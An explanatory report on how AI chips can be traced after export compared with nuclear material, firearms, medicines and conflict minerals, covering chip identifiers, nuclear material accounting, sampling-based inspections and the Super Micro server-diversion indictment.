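# Why AI chips are easier or harder to trace than nuclear material, weapons, medicines and minerals

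## What tracing a controlled good requires

Governments restrict trade in certain goods because of what a buyer might do with them or whom the sale would enrich, and they try to follow those goods after they leave the seller. Nuclear material, weapons, medicines and a handful of minerals have had tracing systems of some kind for years. Controls on AI accelerators (AI chips), the processors that firms build to train and run large AI models, are newer. The United States began to restrict exports of the most capable ones in October 2022. How well tracing can work depends heavily on the goods themselves, including whether they have serial numbers or are powders, and whether they last for decades or, like some medicines, are consumed within a week.

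A regulator who finds an AI accelerator, a kilogram of plutonium, a rifle, a box of tablets and a sack of tantalum ore in a warehouse would have different information for tracing each one. The accelerator has a serial number, from which its maker can look up the model and the first buyer, often a server builder or a distributor, but possibly no one can name the next owner. The plutonium has no serial number. A laboratory can measure its mix of isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in mass) and infer something about the reactor it came from, but the regulator still has to work out whose stock is missing a kilogram. She can usually identify the rifle's maker from its marks. The box of tablets has a batch number and, in many countries, a unique code that a pharmacist can look up. The sack of ore may have a tag from the mine, but without one, nothing on the sack shows where the ore came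 from.

What a missing item suggests depends on the good. If tablets are missing, somebody has probably swallowed them, and if ore is missing, a smelter has probably processed it, because both goods are normally used up. Nobody may notice a missing rifle until police find it at a crime scene. A missing kilogram of plutonium is grave, and an inspectorate exists to detect such losses. A missing AI chip is harder to interpret, because its owner may have sold it, scrapped it or moved it to another building, and often has no duty to record that. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), US export rules require one class of approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules do not require such logs.

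### The four requirements

To answer questions like these, a tracing system needs an identity for each unit or batch, a record of who has held it, some way to check that record against the goods themselves, and a consequence when the two don't match. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, gives a shorter list on its reference cards for weapons tracing: unique marking, record-keeping, and cooperation between states, which means sending and answering requests for records. Checking isn't on that list, presumably because police who have seized a gun already know who had it and need only its earlier history.

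How well a good can be traced depends partly on how specific its identifier is. Drug makers print a batch number on their packs, which is enough for a recall because every pack in the batch may share the fault, but is little help in identifying one stolen box out of fifty thousand. A draft World Health Organization (WHO) policy made the same distinction, according to FDAnews' *WHO Considers Unit-Level Serial Numbers for Drug Tracking*. Serialization, which gives every pack its own number, is probably better than batch numbers for investigating cargo theft and diversion (the movement of a lawful good to a user, place or use that nobody authorised). According to the draft, serialization would also raise manufacturing costs, slow production lines and lead to more rejected packs. The draft warned that checking a number is less useful without a tamper-proof seal, because the number identifies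 the carton and someone may have changed the contents.

Tracing a controlled good requires a record of where it is now as well as of its original sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers controls on dual-use exports, holds licence applications and export filings for chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that these files show cumulative exports but not which chips are in a given building today. An inspector without a current list can still catch a gross mismatch, such as a facility too small to house the thousands of chips shipped to it, but cannot confirm that the right chips are there.

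Checks are hard to do well because inspectors can confirm only what is on site the day they visit. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, lists a similar method of concealment, in which material is borrowed from other facilities for as long as the inspection lasts.

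Consequences depend on whom the law can reach. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the firms that build servers around them are liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on only if they had "knowledge" of an intended diversion. They can't escape liability by ignoring warning signs, because under BIS guidance red flags in a deal create a duty to ask. Foreign resellers are also liable, on the principle that "the law follows the goods", but BIS can only fine them from abroad, and a criminal case requires an indictment and an extradition.

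### Tracking and tracing, items and bulk

Tracing means reconstructing where a found item has been, while tracking means following an item as it moves. The UN's *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* illicit small arms defines tracing as a kind of "systematic tracking", but the procedure it describes starts from a found or seized weapon. The investigator then follows the sales in order, from the factory or the last import to the last lawful owner. The aim, according to *Small Arms Tracing*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), is to find "the point, in space and time" at which the weapon became illicit.

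Medicines regulators want something closer to tracking. WHO's *Country experiences on implementation of traceability for medical products* (2025) describes systems that can follow a product from the last stage of manufacture to the patient and monitor it in nearly real time. Even these systems may not keep out every falsified product, according to the report.

A tracing system can go unused for years as long as sellers keep records and answer inquiries, whereas tracking requires a report of every transfer, including routine ones. But tracing can't start until an item is found, and investigators may never get hold of a smuggled AI chip running in a locked data centre abroad.

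Authorities also have to decide whether to count a good or measure it. Under item control, they track discrete objects that keep their identity, such as rifles, servers and sealed fuel assemblies. Under bulk control, they track a quantity of powder, liquid or gas, which they can only weigh and sample, always with some error. A batch falls between the two because operators handle it as one unit and describe it with one set of measurements. A good can also move between item and bulk control. Spent reactor fuel arrives at a reprocessing plant as countable assemblies, which the plant then dissolves, and ore from separately tagged sacks is mixed together in a smelter's furnace.

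### The five goods

AI accelerators are packaged in several layers. The die is the piece of silicon that a factory cuts from a wafer. Nvidia's H100 package holds one die and stacks of fast memory, while the later B200 has two dies that work as one processor. A module is one of these packages mounted on a circuit board, and people who count "chips" or "GPUs" are usually counting modules. A server is a computer that holds several modules, commonly eight. A rack is a cabinet that holds servers, and Nvidia also sells whole racks that operate as one machine with 72 accelerators. Governments worry about accelerators because they power systems that could support cyberattacks, weapons design or mass surveillance. As CNAS described US rules in December 2024, licensing requirements covered AI chips above certain performance levels if they contained American components or if their makers used American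 tools or software. Licences and export filings list quantities and end users, but an inspector on site checks the serial number of each chip.

Nuclear material means uranium, plutonium and thorium. States control it because some of it can fuel a bomb, and they account for it by weight as well as by item. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which the making of a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The regulator's one kilogram is therefore an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium, and inspectors have to consider that someone may be taking small amounts repeatedly until they add up to one. The agency estimates that a state with its facilities ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in only seven to ten days.

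Weapons here are mainly small arms such as pistols and rifles. The UN instrument separately classes heavier equipment for a crew of two or three as light weapons, including portable launchers for anti-aircraft missiles. According to UNODA, most illicit weapons begin as lawful ones that are later diverted, so tracing has to start with the lawful trade. The unit traced is the individual weapon with its marks. An investigator can use those marks and the weapon's physical features to identify the governments or companies that can help reconstruct its history, according to the Small Arms Survey's (2006) assessment of the UN instrument. The Survey also criticised UN members' failure to agree on compulsory marking at import, where many traces begin.

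Medicines differ because the authorities want them to spread widely. Authorities control the supply to keep out falsified and substandard products and to stop theft and diversion of genuine ones. They trace the batch, the individual pack, or both. A WHO paper for its member states lists nine features that national systems share, including batch-level traceability, serialization and aggregation. Aggregation means recording which packs went into which carton, so that a wholesaler can scan the carton without opening it.

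The minerals are mainly tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Regulators care about where the metal comes from, since it isn't dangerous in itself, because armed groups in and around the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have made money from mines and the roads that lead from them. American and European laws therefore require companies to investigate the origin of their metal. Tracing schemes follow the tagged sack or the lot as far as the smelter. After that, auditors mostly examine the smelter and its purchases.

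### Are chips easy to trace?

The comparison between chips and other controlled goods began when *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows* (Cullen, 2022) asked readers of an online forum for precedents. It imagined a regime in which owners would declare to regulators, in real time, who held which uniquely numbered chips, with penalties for undeclared transfers. Cullen wanted examples of physical, economically important, dual-use objects whose owners and transfers must be registered. He listed fissile material, firearms, some financial instruments, cars and real estate. One reply proposed controlled drugs in British pharmacies, which must store them securely, keep records of prescriptions and dispose of them in set ways. Other suggestions were military equipment, ingredients for explosives and large sums of cash.

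Two years later Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the fullest case that chips suit this treatment. They rest it on four properties of computing power, or "compute":

- Detectability: big AI systems need big installations. They work out that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The property belongs to the cluster, and a single module does not have it.
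- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same computing time. Data and algorithms lack this property once somebody has published them.
- Quantifiability: anyone can count chips, and their speed, memory and bandwidth are measurable.
- Supply chain concentration: one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

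From these they derive a chip registry, in which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a cutting-edge chip so that auditors could detect diversion and assign blame. They worry little about unregistered "ghost chips", because a secret factory near the state of the art would be so hard to build. They don't settle how to put a physical identifier on each chip cheaply without damaging it. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, however, calls the chips "scarce, expensive, and trackable" and reports that manufacturers already tag them with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. A chip's identity can also be verified by computation on the chip itself (attestation), which isn't possible with rifles or ore.

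Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium in an appendix. Uranium mining, milling and enrichment form a slow and expensive chain that inspectors can monitor, and so do chip fabrication and model training. Chips may be easier to monitor because some steps in chipmaking have a single firm, whereas each of the dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues also describe where the comparison fails. A chip does the processing, so it resembles a centrifuge more than it resembles uranium. It also emits no radiation for a detector at a port to pick up. And once a developer releases a trained model, other people can run it without the large number of chips needed to train it, which has no obvious nuclear parallel.

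The opposing claim is about what happens after the first sale. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist in Washington, opposes the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported chips. He argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside devices inside servers, often in facilities that outsiders cannot see into. Even a correct location may not show who uses or controls a chip. An accelerator in Singapore could be serving an American cloud company, or it could be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. He adds that a tracking feature would give hackers a target, that users could reroute or disable its signals, and that honest firms would bear the cost while smugglers kept using shell companies. He would rather have governments vet customers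 and watch resellers.

Supporters of stronger controls concede much of this. CNAS wrote that neither exporters nor officials had a reliable way to know who holds a chip after export. A buyer can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and exposing it can take investigators years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites this lack of knowledge as a reason for governments to start tracking H100 resales immediately, since chips already in circulation lack elaborate built-in safeguards. Avellar and Grunewald favour verification and propose their own registry, but judge that following the full paper trail of every chip "would simply not be feasible", because a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world, and a foreign company's records are out of reach unless its government cooperates. They would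 use export documents more narrowly, to confirm that American companies and their overseas subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers. That check would not cover indirect sales.

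## Serial numbers, labels and substitution

A registry or an export file is useful to an inspector only if she can match an entry in it to the object in front of her. For almost every controlled good, she does this by reading a passive mark, which is a number, code or tag that was attached earlier and does nothing until it is read. Passive marks are cheap, and they mostly work because most owners have no reason to tamper with them. But anyone with access to the good can usually remove its mark, copy it or move it to something else. Goods differ in how hard this is and in whether anyone would notice.

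### Marks on guns, medicines, ore and plutonium

A gun's serial number is on its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Barrels, stocks and slides are replaceable, so a number on one of those could be lost when the part is replaced. US regulations require makers to cut the number at least three thousandths of an inch deep, but a thief can still grind it off in minutes. Stamping compresses the steel under the digits, so a forensic examiner who polishes the surface and applies acid can sometimes make them visible again, unless the thief ground deep enough or drilled the number out. Police who see a ground patch also know that someone tried to conceal the gun's identity. A gun that never had a number is harder to trace, and people who assemble guns at home from kits or 3D-printed parts may never apply one.

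The two-dimensional code on a medicine pack holds a product code, a batch number, an expiry date and a serial number for that pack. Because the code is simply printed on the box, a counterfeiter can photograph it and print it on thousands of others. European Union rules require serial numbers so random that a guess has less than a one in ten thousand chance of being right, so counterfeiters have to copy real codes. A pharmacist scans each pack before handing it over, and a database then marks the number as used. If a second pack with the same number is scanned at another pharmacy, the scan fails. The check finds duplicates but can't show which pack is genuine. If the fake is scanned first, a patient takes it and the real pack is rejected later. Even so, each copied code works for only one sale within the system, which makes bulk copying much less profitable.

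The main scheme for tracing tin, tantalum and tungsten from central Africa uses numbered plastic tags. An agent attaches one to the sack at the mine and another when a trader buys the ore, and records the numbers and weights in a logbook. The tag identifies only the sack, so anyone with spare tags can put them on ore from a militia-controlled mine, and investigators have repeatedly reported tags for sale. Tags can trace ore only as far as the smelter. Before smelting, a geologist can compare mineral grains with reference samples from known mines to judge whether the declared origin is plausible. The origin of gold can be lost sooner, since a small trader can melt it with a torch. Refiners stamp new marks on the bars they cast, but criminals forge those too. In the late 2010s, banks and refiners found kilogram bars of real gold with fake Swiss refinery stamps, apparently made to sell metal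 that a reputable refiner would have turned away.

Nuclear fuel assemblies have engraved serial numbers, but nobody can engrave a powder or a solution, so operators number the container and inspectors seal it. The IAEA's traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes over a loop of wire. Before issuing it, the agency records the random scratches on the inside of the cap, and after an inspector removes it, staff in Vienna compare the scratches with the record, so a forger would have to reproduce them. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the container since the last visit, but it can't show what was inside when the container was sealed, so inspectors also have to measure the contents.

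If somebody seizes plutonium or uranium without its container, a laboratory can learn a good deal from the isotopes:

- The share of plutonium-240 rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so a low share suggests that the operator was making plutonium for weapons.
- Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemists remove the americium when they purify plutonium, so the amount that has built up since then dates the last purification.
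- Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature. A measurable amount in a sample means that some of the uranium has been through a reactor.

Laboratory analysis of seized nuclear material can show how and when it was processed, but much less reliably where. In 1999 Bulgarian customs officers at Ruse, on the Danube, found a few grams of highly enriched uranium hidden in a car. American scientists worked out that it contained reprocessed reactor fuel and was last purified in 1993. The wax and paper around the capsule pointed to eastern Europe, but the scientists could not identify the facility. A laboratory generally needs a sample from the suspected source to compare with the seized one, and the state that owns the source may not want to supply it.

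### The layers of marks on a chip

An AI chip gets several identifiers during production. While the die is still part of a wafer, the factory can record its production lot, wafer and coordinates on that wafer. Test equipment then writes an electronic chip identifier (ECID) into the silicon. The packaging plant prints or etches text on the outside of the package. The module gets a board serial number, usually on a sticker and in the board's memory, and the server builder puts a label with a separate serial number on the chassis.

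| Mark | How someone reads it | What destroys or changes it | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory record of wafer and die | By asking the manufacturer | An insider who edits the database | Stays the same |
| ECID | Through a test port on the board | Extra blown fuses can spoil it; rewriting it requires a laboratory | Stays with the die |
| Package marking | By eye, after removing the heatsink | Sanding and reprinting | Stays with the package |
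| Board serial number | From a sticker or with software | A new sticker, or a move to another board | Changes if the board does |
| Server label | By eye | Heat and a replacement sticker | Stays on the chassis, whatever is inside |

The ECID is by far the hardest of these to fake. Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that it typically encodes the wafer lot, the wafer number and the die's coordinates, which together identify one spot on one wafer. The factory writes it by blowing fuses, which are tiny links in the circuit that cannot be restored. Someone with electrical access to the chip could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but could not change it to a number of their choosing. That would require stripping off the package, rebuilding the circuitry with a focused ion beam (a tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale) and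 resealing the chip. A laboratory could then look for signs of repackaging. In principle it could also detect traces of the acids used to remove the package, although Cankaya found no published work that demonstrates this. Altering even one chip this way would be a serious laboratory project, and a smuggler would have to repeat it for thousands of chips.

Reading an ECID is easier, because an inspector only has to connect a standard adapter to four or five pins of the test port, often called JTAG, and does not need to open the chip's package. It is still slower than reading a sticker, because she has to open the server to reach the pins. Chipmakers also often lock test ports on finished products to keep attackers out, so she might need Nvidia's help. Running Nvidia's management software is quicker, and it can display the board serial number and a separate identifier for the processor. But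 the server's owner controls the computer that displays these identifiers and could make it show false ones. A secret key inside the chip would reduce the need to trust that computer.

Resale alone changes none of these marks, but repair can change several. If a technician replaces a failed module, the server keeps its label but contains a different chip, so the label identifies only the chassis. The builder's records may link that chassis to its original modules, but they are out of date after the first swap. An owner could even sell eight working H100s from a server and replace them with eight dead ones without changing the label. A workshop can also unsolder a package and mount it on a new board, which gives the old die a new board serial number. Chinese workshops do this when they turn high-end gaming cards into cards that fit in servers.

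An ECID can help in a smuggling case only if someone has kept a list of ECIDs. Cankaya argues that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, almost certainly has one. This is an inference from industry practice, but a reasonable one, because factories use such numbers to track faults. Cankaya worries that an insider could edit the list. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about the company's newest process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on TSMC screens. An employee with similar access to production records might be able to erase evidence that certain chips existed.

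The proposed remedy is a Merkle tree, which condenses a database into one short fingerprint that changes if any entry changes. TSMC would publish a new fingerprint with each batch of chips and keep the identifiers themselves private, but could show them to cleared inspectors if needed. This would cost almost nothing. It would protect the record of what TSMC made, but Cankaya acknowledges that it is harder to establish where the chips went. An investigator would still have to connect the ECID to a board, the board to a server and the server to a buyer, using several companies' records. Cankaya points to a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin that would close this gap by having each company cryptographically sign the ECID as it hands the chip on.

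### The Super Micro case

The largest US prosecution for chip smuggling so far partly concerns stickers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but what follows is an allegation against Liaw and Chang.

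According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. False documents named Company-1 as the end user. Tom's Hardware, in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, reports that Company-1 was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware.

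Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025, but how much of that equipment reached China is less certain. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI notes that the indictment gives a figure for only about $510 million of diverted servers, all from a few weeks in April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of what Company-1 ordered went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that servers worth $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion did. It estimates that the whole purchase contained roughly 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or about 10,000 servers with eight chips each.

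Orders on that scale worried Super Micro's own compliance staff, who put holds on shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly helped to manage access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

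The defendants also allegedly staged thousands of dummies, non-working physical replicas, to show auditors at the places where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real servers. They put some in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. That December, the Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, came to check the same purchases, and the group reused some of the dummies. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker unpacked them and used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, presumably because warm adhesive releases without tearing the label. They then repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes while surveillance cameras recorded them. The Indian Express article *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the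 inspection. Avellar and Grunewald write that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

Accounts of the case disagree about where the stickers came from. Tom's Hardware reports that workers peeled them off the real servers and put them on the dummies. The Department of Justice says only that the two men removed and affixed labels. It also says the real servers had already gone to China, so the stickers removed in the warehouse that day were probably on dummies or boxes. The men may have been relabeling dummies already used in the August audit to match a different list of serial numbers. It is unclear whether the replacement stickers were originals or reprints, though the Department does not claim that anyone printed copies.

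Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors. He admitted four counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, conspiracy to smuggle goods, conspiracy to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice, which was not in the March indictment. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Chang has not appeared in court. Tom's Hardware gave 2 November 2026 as the start of Liaw's trial, but Patel (2026) writes in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the court has moved it to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. No other report seems to confirm the later date. Super Micro is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on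 Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company called the alleged conduct a breach of its policies and controls.

### Moved labels and cloned codes

An inspector who reads a serial number off a box learns only that the box has a sticker with that number. She has to assume that the box holds a server, that the server holds eight accelerators, and that they are the eight on her list. These assumptions are usually true because deceiving her takes a lot of work, but the work is profitable when servers sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

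This resembles the cloned medicine code, where a valid number is attached to a worthless product, but scanning works less well against it. A pharmacy system catches clones because the copy and the original are both scanned on the same network. The genuine server is in a Chinese data centre, where nobody is scanning for the Commerce Department. If the smugglers moved the original sticker, there is no duplicate to find. A printed copy would be noticed only if somebody later used the genuine server's number, for example to ask Super Micro for a repair, and a buyer of smuggled servers has good reason to go to an independent workshop instead.

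A medicine code is also meant to work only once. The pharmacist's scan deactivates it, so any later use is suspicious. But an inspector may need to check a server's number every year for as long as the server runs, so she hopes to see the same number again. The same replicas could therefore pass one inspection and be reused at a later one.

Relabelling can also hide what a good is, which helps a smuggler more at a border than in a warehouse. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case over $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors described shipping papers that listed "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers". Prosecutors also accused two other people of trying to mislabel chips bound for China. A customs officer who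 opened such a shipment would find circuit boards, and would need to know Nvidia's products fairly well to see that the description was false. A rifle in a crate marked "machine parts" would be much easier to recognise.

To make substitution harder, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people who meet them against names submitted in advance, examine stickers for tampering, and test the equipment to confirm that it works. An empty replica would fail this last test because it wouldn't turn on. But a server with eight H100s can draw around ten kilowatts, and an ordinary warehouse may not be able to power many of them at once, so inspectors would test a sample. A working server with the wrong chips would pass the test. To catch it, an inspector would have to read board serial numbers or ECIDs and compare them with a list from the manufacturer.

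Nuclear inspectors' seals are another possible model. Super Micro could close each box at the factory with a seal as hard to reproduce as the IAEA's scratched caps, and anyone staging dummies would have to forge thousands of seals. This would help only with servers in transit or storage, since a customer has to break the seal to use the machine. But Company-1's servers were supposedly still in storage, so a missing seal would have been a reason to open the box.

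## Counting items and measuring bulk material

An inspector who has confirmed that one box holds the right server still has to find out whether the other servers are there. Nuclear accountants answer this kind of question with a sum that works for any good. They start with the last stocktake, add everything that has arrived since, subtract everything that has left, and compare the result with a new stocktake. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

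MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A positive figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) means that less material is present than was recorded, and a negative figure means that there is more. According to the IAEA's glossary, MUF should be zero where operators handle only whole items, as at most reactors, and any other figure indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, inspectors expect a nonzero figure even if nobody has taken anything.

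### The balance at a plutonium plant

A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from dissolved reactor fuel. To estimate how much has entered, the operator measures the volume of liquid in a tank and the concentration in a small sample, and both measurements have errors. Some plutonium stays behind in pipes and filters, and some leaves in the waste. When such a plant balances its plutonium accounts, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1%, expressed as a standard deviation. The figure is 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant and 25% for a waste store. The agency set these values in the 1970s from operating experience and considers them achievable in normal operation.

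Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant. A standard deviation of one percent is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant with no diversion would report a gain or loss of more than 80 kg about one year in three.

Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a loss should raise an alarm. They usually want few false alarms, and the glossary mentions a rate of 1%. At this plant, that would set the alarm threshold at a loss of about 186 kg. If somebody stole 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from 1% to only 1.3%. It would reach 95% only if the thief took nearly 320 kg, or about 40 significant quantities.

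Closing the balance more often helps somewhat. A monthly balance would cover about 667 kg with a standard deviation of 6.7 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out more. Small thefts spread over the year are harder to catch. If the monthly errors were purely random, they would partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the whole year would be about 23 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument reads consistently too high or too low, and if all the error were of that kind, the standard deviation for the year would again be 80 kg. The operator would also have to estimate the amount of plutonium inside the running equipment each month.

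Japan's older, smaller plant at Tokai shows how long such a discrepancy can last. In 2003 the government disclosed that over about 25 years the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected, around 3% of the total. After a review, officials attributed most of the gap to causes such as plutonium in the waste and radioactive decay, but 59 kg remained unexplained. Nobody has produced evidence of theft, though the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

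### What seals and cameras add

The IAEA distinguishes two ways to hide a theft in the accounts. In "diversion into MUF", the thief falsifies nothing and relies on measurement error to cover the loss. In "diversion into D", the thief takes material from a container but leaves it recorded as full. An inspector who measures that container can detect the false record if her instruments are good enough. At a large plant, she can't count on measurement to expose diversion into MUF, so she also has to monitor the routes by which material could leave.

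Inspectors call this containment and surveillance. Containment means the walls, vessels and containers that keep material in place, and surveillance means watching them in person or with instruments. After measuring a drum, an inspector can seal it and check the seal on the next visit instead of measuring the contents again. The IAEA uses metal cap seals as well as battery-powered ones, which have a loop of optical fibre, record every opening and can report it remotely. Detectors at doorways pick up radiation from passing material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the IAEA's count of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world.

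Seals, cameras and detectors give inspectors evidence separate from the material balance, but they don't make the balance more accurate. Even if the accounts wouldn't reveal the loss of 8 kg, a thief would still have to get the material past a camera and a detector. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, since a worker may have damaged it by accident, so inspectors measure the material again. Where remeasuring would be difficult, they normally use two containment or surveillance measures together.

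Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned such diversions but never attempted them. This record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that safeguards work at large reprocessing plants than at reactors, because hardly any country under those safeguards has run such a plant, and a diversion hidden in material unaccounted for (MUF) might never be detected.

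### The same balance for chips

If a data centre begins the year with 10,000 accelerators, receives 1,200 and ships out 300, it should have 10,900 by its records. If staff count 10,900, material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero, with no margin of error. If they count 10,880, twenty accelerators are missing, and an owner with a list of serial numbers can identify them. A shortfall of the same proportion in a plutonium plant would be well within measurement error.

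A site's chip records can be wrong, for example because a technician replaced a failed module and forgot to log it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If technicians forgot to record one in ten replacements, four or five entries would be wrong, and a manager could probably correct them from the repair invoices.

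False records are more serious. An owner could sell 500 chips and keep them on the list. The owner could also report them as scrapped, using a false certificate of destruction, which would bring the balance back to zero. Nuclear inspectors call entries such as waste discards "MUF tuners" (MUF stands for "material unaccounted for") when an operator could use them to adjust the balance and conceal a theft.

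Even so, chips can be counted exactly, which prevents a smuggler from hiding a loss in measurement error. Hiding one requires a false entry, a substitute or an inspector who never checks. A count alone won't reveal a substitute, so inspectors have to compare identifiers. They also need to know what the owner bought to notice a gap like the one investigators suspected between purchases and visible stock at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company.

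Cameras could also reduce the need to recount chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to check that none leaves. Governments could start immediately, because this requires no new chip technology, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in.

### Checking a sample

An inspector doesn't have to check every chip. Suppose the owner has secretly sold a fraction f of a large stock. If she picks one chip at random from the list, the chance that it is still there is 1 − f. If she picks n chips, the chance that all of them are still there is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. Her chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

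1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the stock is missing, an inspector who checks 60 items at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one missing. For the same chance, she needs 299 checks if 1% is missing and nearly 3,000 if 0.1% is missing. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing fraction.

The size of the stock hardly matters once it is large. Sixty checks work nearly as well for a million chips as for 10,000. The IAEA uses a slightly different formula, n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), because an inspector doesn't check the same item twice. Here n is the number of checks, N is the number of items, D is the number a thief would have to take or falsify, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. With β at 5%, the formula again gives 60 checks if 500 of 10,000 chips are gone, and 52 if ten of 200 are gone.

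Nuclear inspectors often need much larger samples because a dangerous quantity may fit in a few containers. In a store of 1,000 cans that should each hold 2 kg of plutonium, four empty cans would mean a significant quantity was missing. By the same formula, an inspector would have to measure 528 cans, more than half the store. Chips are easier only if governments can tolerate the loss of many of them, and states haven't agreed on a significant quantity for chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months. Even with a fairly generous threshold of 1,000 missing chips, a country with a million chips would need about 3,000 checks, because the missing chips would be only 0.1% of the total.

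Random return requests allow such checks without travel. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS would keep a registry of chips and their owners and draw serial numbers from it at random. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the selected chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the identifiers and return the chips, and BIS could lend replacements from a reserve in the meantime. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never arrived, an investigation or on-site audit would follow. Trials could start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

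If an owner of 10,000 chips had sold 500 of them, five requests a month would expose the sale within a year about 95% of the time. That calculation depends on several things:

- The registry is complete. BIS can't ask for a chip that it doesn't know about, such as one that a foreign reseller never reported.
- The draw is random and the owner can't predict it. Otherwise the owner will keep the chips that BIS is likely to request and sell others.
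- A missing chip stays missing. The short deadline makes it harder to fly one back from another country, though two days may be long enough for a well-organised smuggler.
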